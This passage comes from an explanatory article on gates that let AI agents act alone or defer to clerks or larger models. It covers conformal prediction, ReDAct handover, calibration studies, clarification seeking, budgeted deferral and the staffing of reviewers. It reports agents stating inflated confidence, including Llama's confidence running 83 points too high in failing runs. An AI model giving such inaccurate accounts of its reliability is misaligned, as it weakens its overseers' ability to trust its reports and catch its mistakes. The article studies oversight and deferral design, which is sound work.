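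Distance from past data is closer to a count. The agent represents each case as an embedding and measures the distance from the new case to its 50th nearest neighbour in the record. That distance is at most r exactly when at least 50 recorded cases lie within r, so a gate on the distance is the same rule as a gate on the number of neighbours. This rule misses dangerous changes that hardly alter the embedding. For example, if the payment software changes but the invoices don't, the distance stays the same.

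### What conformal prediction guarantees

*Conformal prediction* replaces a single answer with a set of answers that includes the right one with a chosen probability. For the invoice agent, a standard version has four steps:

1. The company collects n past cases that the model didn't train on and whose right action it knows.
2. It gives each case a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right action.
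3. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off. Here α is the tolerated share of misses.
4. For a new case, the set includes every action whose score is at or below the cut-off.

With 99 cases and α at 10%, the cut-off is the 90th-lowest score. The guarantee requires the old cases and the new one to be *exchangeable*, which means that the 100 cases were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 positions, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This holds even if the model is poor, though a poor model produces larger sets.

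A simple gate lets the agent act when the set contains only one action. Suppose the cut-off is 0.7, so the set includes every action with a probability of at least 30%. The set for the overpriced invoice contains two actions, clear and hold, so the invoice goes to a clerk. The set for the foreign invoice contains only one, so the agent pays it. Conformal prediction corrects the model's confidence on average, but it still sorts cases by that confidence.

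The 90% is also an average over all cases. First invoices in a foreign currency make up about one case in a thousand in the made-up log, so the set could be wrong for every one of them without violating the guarantee. The 90% doesn't apply separately to the cases in which the agent acts, either. A 10% error rate allows 100 misses in 1,000 invoices. If 800 of those invoices have a set with only one member, all 100 misses could be among them, and the agent would be wrong in 12.5% of the cases where it acted alone.

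After a distribution shift, the old scores no longer describe the new cases. If 20% of invoices are now of a kind whose sets never include the right action, and sets for the rest still include it 90% of the time, overall coverage falls to 72%. The sets may be as small as before, in which case the gate won't defer more often.

*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to open-ended answers, where the possibilities can't all be listed. The extended method samples several answers from a language model and may add a label, "Everything Else", for all the answers the model hasn't produced. It applies Good-Turing estimation to the sampled answers to help decide when to add this label. It stops sampling once another sample would barely reduce the missing mass, the estimated probability of an answer the model hasn't produced. In tests on three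 tasks with two language models, it needed the label less often than earlier conformal methods while keeping the promised coverage.

A gate could defer whenever the set includes "Everything Else". But the missing mass here concerns the model's answers to one question, whereas blind-spot mass concerns kinds of case in a log. If the model gives ten identical answers about an unfamiliar invoice, the estimated missing mass is zero. Calibration on past cases accounts for models that are often consistently wrong, but again only on average and only if the new case is exchangeable with the old ones.

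### A small model that hands over to a larger one

ReDAct (April 2026) applies this kind of gate to agents that act in many steps. A small, cheap model reasons about the next step and then proposes an action. If the proposal's uncertainty exceeds a threshold, a larger model does its own reasoning and chooses the action instead.

To choose a signal, Piatrashyn and colleagues recorded 100 runs of a small model, Qwen3-80B, in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating food or putting an object away. Another language model, GPT-5.2, labeled 1,555 steps correct and 856 incorrect. The team then compared 15 signals by AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen incorrect step has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1. Mean token entropy scored 0.710 and perplexity 0.684. Signals based on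 repeated sampling need more computation but scored lower, between 0.545 and 0.671. Mean token entropy dropped to 0.596 when the team computed it from the model's reasoning instead of its chosen action.

They set the threshold so that the larger model would have taken over five times per task in the recorded runs, then tested the gate on 400 new ALFWorld tasks. They also ran 200 tasks in MiniGrid, where the agent has to find a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. The table shows the results for Qwen3-80B with GPT-5.2 as the larger model. In the "random" row, the larger model took over at randomly chosen steps.

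| Method | ALFWorld success | ALFWorld cost | MiniGrid success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 68.3% | $9 | 85.5% |
| Handover at random | 77.0% | $14 | 93.0% |
| Handover by perplexity | 80.8% | $16 | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 78.3% | $45 | 99.0% |

On ALFWorld, the gate handed over about 15% of steps and did as well as GPT-5.2 alone at a little over a third of the cost. On MiniGrid, it closed most of the gap to GPT-5.2 but still scored four points lower.

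Much of the improvement comes simply from using the larger model. Random handover raised ALFWorld success by 8.7 points, and choosing the steps by perplexity added another 3.8. The standard errors on the two results are 1.1 and 2.6 points, so the extra 3.8 points could be due to chance. The MiniGrid result is somewhat more encouraging, because handover by perplexity succeeded more often than random handover with fewer calls to the larger model (697 versus 892).

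In ALFWorld, most handovers triggered by uncertainty came late in a task, which is less encouraging for a gate meant to prevent irreversible mistakes. Piatrashyn and colleagues explain that the small model becomes more uncertain as it goes further down a bad path. The uncertainty score may therefore partly reflect that something has already gone wrong.

The larger model took over about 3.6 times per ALFWorld task instead of the intended five, probably in part because the team set the threshold on runs without handovers. Once the larger model starts to act, the small model encounters different situations, and its uncertainty scores change. A gate can therefore cause a distribution shift by itself, so a company should set its threshold on runs in which the gate is already working. The same applies to a count threshold if the company wants to predict how many cases will reach its clerks.

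### Confidence over a long task

Signals that work for single answers can be nearly useless for predicting whether an agent will complete a whole task. Oh and colleagues tested three of them on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service tasks where the agent talks to a user and updates a database. They averaged token probabilities, entropy and the model's stated confidence separately over each conversation. Across two models and two kinds of business, the AUROC for predicting the outcome ranged from 0.47 to 0.69.

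*ReDAct*, by contrast, used the signals to detect bad steps, as a gate must. But a step may look fine and still lead to failure because the agent misunderstood a tool or the user earlier.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, asked agents at every step how likely they were to complete the task. They compared the answers with a forecast based only on the number of steps taken so far. In ALFWorld, with a limit of 50 steps, the simple forecast was much better:

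| Model | Tasks attempted | Success rate | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 512 | 51.4% | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 416 | 31.7% | 0.293 | 0.768 |

The step number works because successful runs end early and failing ones continue towards the limit. Llama's figure is well below 0.5, so its reported confidence was generally higher in runs that later failed. Over the last ten steps, its stated chance of success was 83 percentage points too high.

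Both models also failed to detect when they first went wrong. Lin and colleagues used ALFWorld's built-in expert planner, which calculates how many steps remain from any point, to identify the first step that took the agent further from its goal. This step came, on average, about a third of the way through a run for Qwen and a fifth for Llama, and the agents' average confidence in it was about 85%. In around 60% of these runs the agent later recovered the lost progress, but no more than 10% of them ended in success, because the detour had used up too many steps.

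A stronger model's confidence isn't necessarily more accurate. On 300 questions that required searching through documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded more often than an older Qwen model (71.7% against 65.7%), but its confidence was further from its actual success rate, and it was overconfident at every step number. Still, on these short tasks, its stated confidence separated successes from failures better than the step number did. The best signal therefore depends on the task as well as the model, so a company has to test the signals on its own cases.

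Recalibration doesn't solve this. It replaces each stated confidence with the success rate observed at that level, which makes the numbers right on average but can't make them rank the steps any better. For Llama, it produced nearly the same forecast at every step, about 11%, which was useless for choosing when to defer. That figure matched the average success rate across all recorded steps, where long failing runs count heavily because they contribute many steps.

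### When the request is incomplete

A low confidence score doesn't show whom the agent should ask. If a user asks for "a shirt" without naming a colour, the agent should ask the user, because a more capable model wouldn't know the colour either. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) therefore has the agent report at each step both its confidence in the proposed action and a score from 0 to 1 for how incomplete the request is. If the incompleteness score is 0.5 or higher, the agent must ask for clarification.

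The June 2026 tests used five language models and two simulations, WebShop (online shopping) and ALFWorld (household tasks), with 100 tasks per setting. Matsnev removed details from half of the requests and measured how well each agent chose when to ask. The measure, F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of the agent's questions that concerned an incomplete request and the share of incomplete requests that led to a question. The table shows averages over the five models. The last row follows from the definition, since an agent that always asks will ask about every incomplete request, and half of its questions will concern one.

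| Method | Shopping F1 | Household F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One confidence score | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| One confidence score, kept in the agent's memory | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Separate score for the request | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Always ask | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Separating the two kinds of doubt clearly helped, but on average the method did worse than always asking on shopping requests and only slightly better on household ones. GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on only 10.5% of the incomplete shopping requests. Always asking would annoy users, but F1 doesn't fully penalise this when half the requests are incomplete. If only one request in twenty were incomplete, always asking would have an F1 of about 0.10.

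The extra instructions also lowered average task success across all five test settings, from 28.6% with a single confidence score to 27.0% with two. Matsnev attributes the drop to the model using part of its reasoning to judge whether the request is complete.

His results support Lin and colleagues' warning about the length of a run. With GPT-5.1 in ordinary ALFWorld tasks, multiplying the confidence scores from all steps gave an AUROC of 0.909, but dividing 1 by the number of steps, without using the scores, gave 0.957.

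A count doesn't detect incomplete requests well either. Requests for "a shirt" may be very common, so the count would be high even though the colour is missing. The agent could learn that guessing the colour usually goes wrong only if it kept a record of its success on requests that don't name one.

### An act-or-defer gate with an error budget

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, combine confidence with a count. Three language models discuss a multiple-choice question for up to four rounds. After each round, the system averages their probabilities and notes two numbers, the probability of the leading answer and its margin over the next. It then looks up the k past questions with the most similar pair of numbers and calculates a lower bound on the chance that the leading answer is right:

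bound = share of the k answers that were right − allowance for differences among them − √(ln(12/δ)/(2k))

The last term is Hoeffding's margin, widened because the system checks up to four rounds and three values of k. The system answers as soon as the bound reaches a required level and passes the question to a person if it never does. With δ at 3%, as in the experiments, and k at its maximum of 512, the last term is 7.6 percentage points. Even a perfect record among the neighbours can't raise the bound above 92.4%, so the method would need far more neighbours to certify the 99% or 99.9% that a payment might require.

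The neighbours are past cases with similar confidence scores, and they may have nothing else in common with the new case. If the models give a foreign-currency invoice a 99% confidence score, the system finds hundreds of neighbours among ordinary invoices. That count doesn't measure how much experience the system has with foreign-currency invoices.

The user sets a budget, which is the largest share of all questions that the system may answer wrongly without asking. The table shows the four main tests.

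| Test | Error rate if it always answered | Budget | Answered alone | Accuracy when it did | Left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogiQA | 24% | 31% | 28% | 89% | 72% |
| MMLU-Pro | 16% | 38% | 71% | 94% | 29% |
| ARC-Challenge | 5% | 22% | 76% | 97% | 25% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 8% | 33% | 84% | 96% | 16% |

The system answered wrongly without supervision on only 2% to 4% of all questions. But the budgets are so generous that a system that always answered after the last round would have stayed within all of them, so at these settings the guarantee adds no information beyond the ordinary error rate.

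A plain threshold on the leading answer's probability, tuned to answer the same share of questions, came within 0.4 points of the method's accuracy on all four tests. Wang and colleagues accept this and argue that their method's advantage is that it derives the threshold from a declared budget before deployment. However, they chose each budget by searching on training data, so the method was still tuned for each task.

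The guarantee holds only if the cases are exchangeable, the allowance for differences among neighbours is large enough, and the two numbers capture nearly everything that matters about the discussion. Wang and colleagues provide checks that can expose bad violations of these conditions but can't prove that the conditions are met.

### A guarantee for a changing world

Neither the guarantees above nor the rule of three holds if the cases change arbitrarily. The guarantees for agents with a mentor can cover new situations, but only if the agent can measure how far those situations are from old ones.

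Talli, Popovski and Simeone (2026), in *Risk-Aware Online Conformal State Probing*, give a guarantee that holds for any sequence of situations. Their agent controls something it can't see continuously, such as a distant robot, and must decide when to pay for a look at its true state. The invoice agent's equivalent would be a clerk's check that reveals the right action. The method works as follows:

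1. The agent estimates the chance that its proposed action is a serious mistake.
2. If the estimate is at or above a threshold, it checks. Otherwise it still checks with a small fixed probability ρ.
3. If a random check reveals a mistake that the estimate missed, the agent lowers the threshold so that it will check more often.
4. If a check prompted by the estimate reveals a mistake, it raises the threshold slightly. Other checks leave the threshold unchanged.

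The random checks allow the method to cope with change. If a software update makes the estimates worthless, the checks will catch some of the resulting mistakes, and each mistake caught lowers the threshold. A fixed threshold on entropy or a count does not adjust in this way.

The guarantee limits the share of would-be mistakes that the agent makes without checking. Over time this share is at most a chosen level α plus a margin, whose largest term after N would-be mistakes is

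√[(2(1 − ρ)/(ρN)) · ln(2/δ)]

For 95% confidence, random checks on 5% of decisions and a step size of 0.1, the full margin is about 47 percentage points after 1,000 would-be mistakes and about 4 points after 100,000. If one decision in a hundred would be a mistake, reaching 100,000 takes ten million decisions. The guarantee therefore suits systems that make many small, reversible decisions. It can't ensure that the agent checks before a single disastrous decision, such as a payment that empties the account.

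Talli and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with 30 states and a target of 30%, averaging the results of 100 runs of 100,000 steps each. The method met the target whether the agent's estimates were accurate, overconfident or underconfident. Overconfident estimates led to more checks, as they should. The guarantee depends on a check always revealing the best action, so a clerk's errors would weaken it.

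### Using counts together with other signals

Lin and colleagues' step number is the closest any of these experiments comes to testing a count, but it measures the length of the current run, not past experience. Wang and colleagues count past cases, but only by confidence. Piatrashyn and colleagues compare 15 signals, none of them a count. Pal and Bhattacharya's procurement gate uses both a count and entropy, but the count caused hardly any of its deferrals.

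A fair comparison would defer the same number of cases under each signal and count the mistakes that remain. It would report familiar cases, unfamiliar cases and cases after a change separately, since an overall average would mostly reflect the familiar ones. It would also need a random baseline, which was hard to beat in ALFWorld.

Until somebody runs such a test, the argument for combining the signals is that they fail on different invoices. A gate should defer when either the count is below 50 or the entropy is above 1 bit, which catches both the foreign invoice and the overpriced one. If the company averaged the two signals instead, the model's confidence about the foreign invoice could cancel out the lack of records.

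Combining uncertainty signals doesn't help when they all leave out the same fact, such as a change of bank details. The company needs a separate rule that sends any such change to a clerk.

Each added condition also sends more work to people. If two conditions each select 15% of cases, together they select between 15% and 30%, depending on how much they overlap.

### How many cases reviewers can handle

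Suppose a company receives 1,000 invoices a day and a clerk can check 80. A gate that left 16% to 72% of cases to people, the range in Wang and colleagues' main tests, would need two to nine clerks. When a gate defers individual steps, even a low deferral rate can require many people, because each task has many steps. ReDAct handed 15% of steps in ALFWorld to a larger model, or 3.6 steps per task. If clerks handled those steps instead, at the same rate of 80 a day, 1,000 tasks a day would require 45 clerks.

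Most of the checks would find nothing wrong. The best signal in Piatrashyn and colleagues' comparison had an AUROC of 0.71. If its scores follow bell curves of equal width for right and wrong actions, a gate that defers 15% of the right actions catches about 40% of the wrong ones. If 1% of the agent's actions are wrong, clerks then make about 38 checks for each mistake they find. At €5 a check, this costs €190 per mistake, compared with €500 if the company chose the cases at random. That is well worth paying if a wrong payment costs €5,000, but a clerk who sees 37 correct proposals for every wrong one may stop looking closely. The company can test for this by occasionally adding an invoice it knows is wrong.

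Staffing for the average number of deferrals isn't enough to prevent long waits. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from deferral to decision is the average length of a check divided by the share of the clerk's time that is free. If checks average five minutes, decisions take an average of 25 minutes when the clerk is busy 80% of the time and 100 minutes when the clerk is busy 95% of the time.

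The largest surges in deferrals are likely to come when the agent most needs supervision. Suppose two clerks can check 160 invoices a day and the gate normally defers 150. If a new tax rule makes many invoices unfamiliar and the gate defers 600 a day, the backlog grows by 440 a day. If the company keeps adjusting the threshold to hold deferrals at 150, the agent will pay most of the unfamiliar invoices without a clerk checking them. The company should leave the threshold unchanged and have the agent hold the excess invoices until a clerk is free, starting with those where a delay does the least harm.
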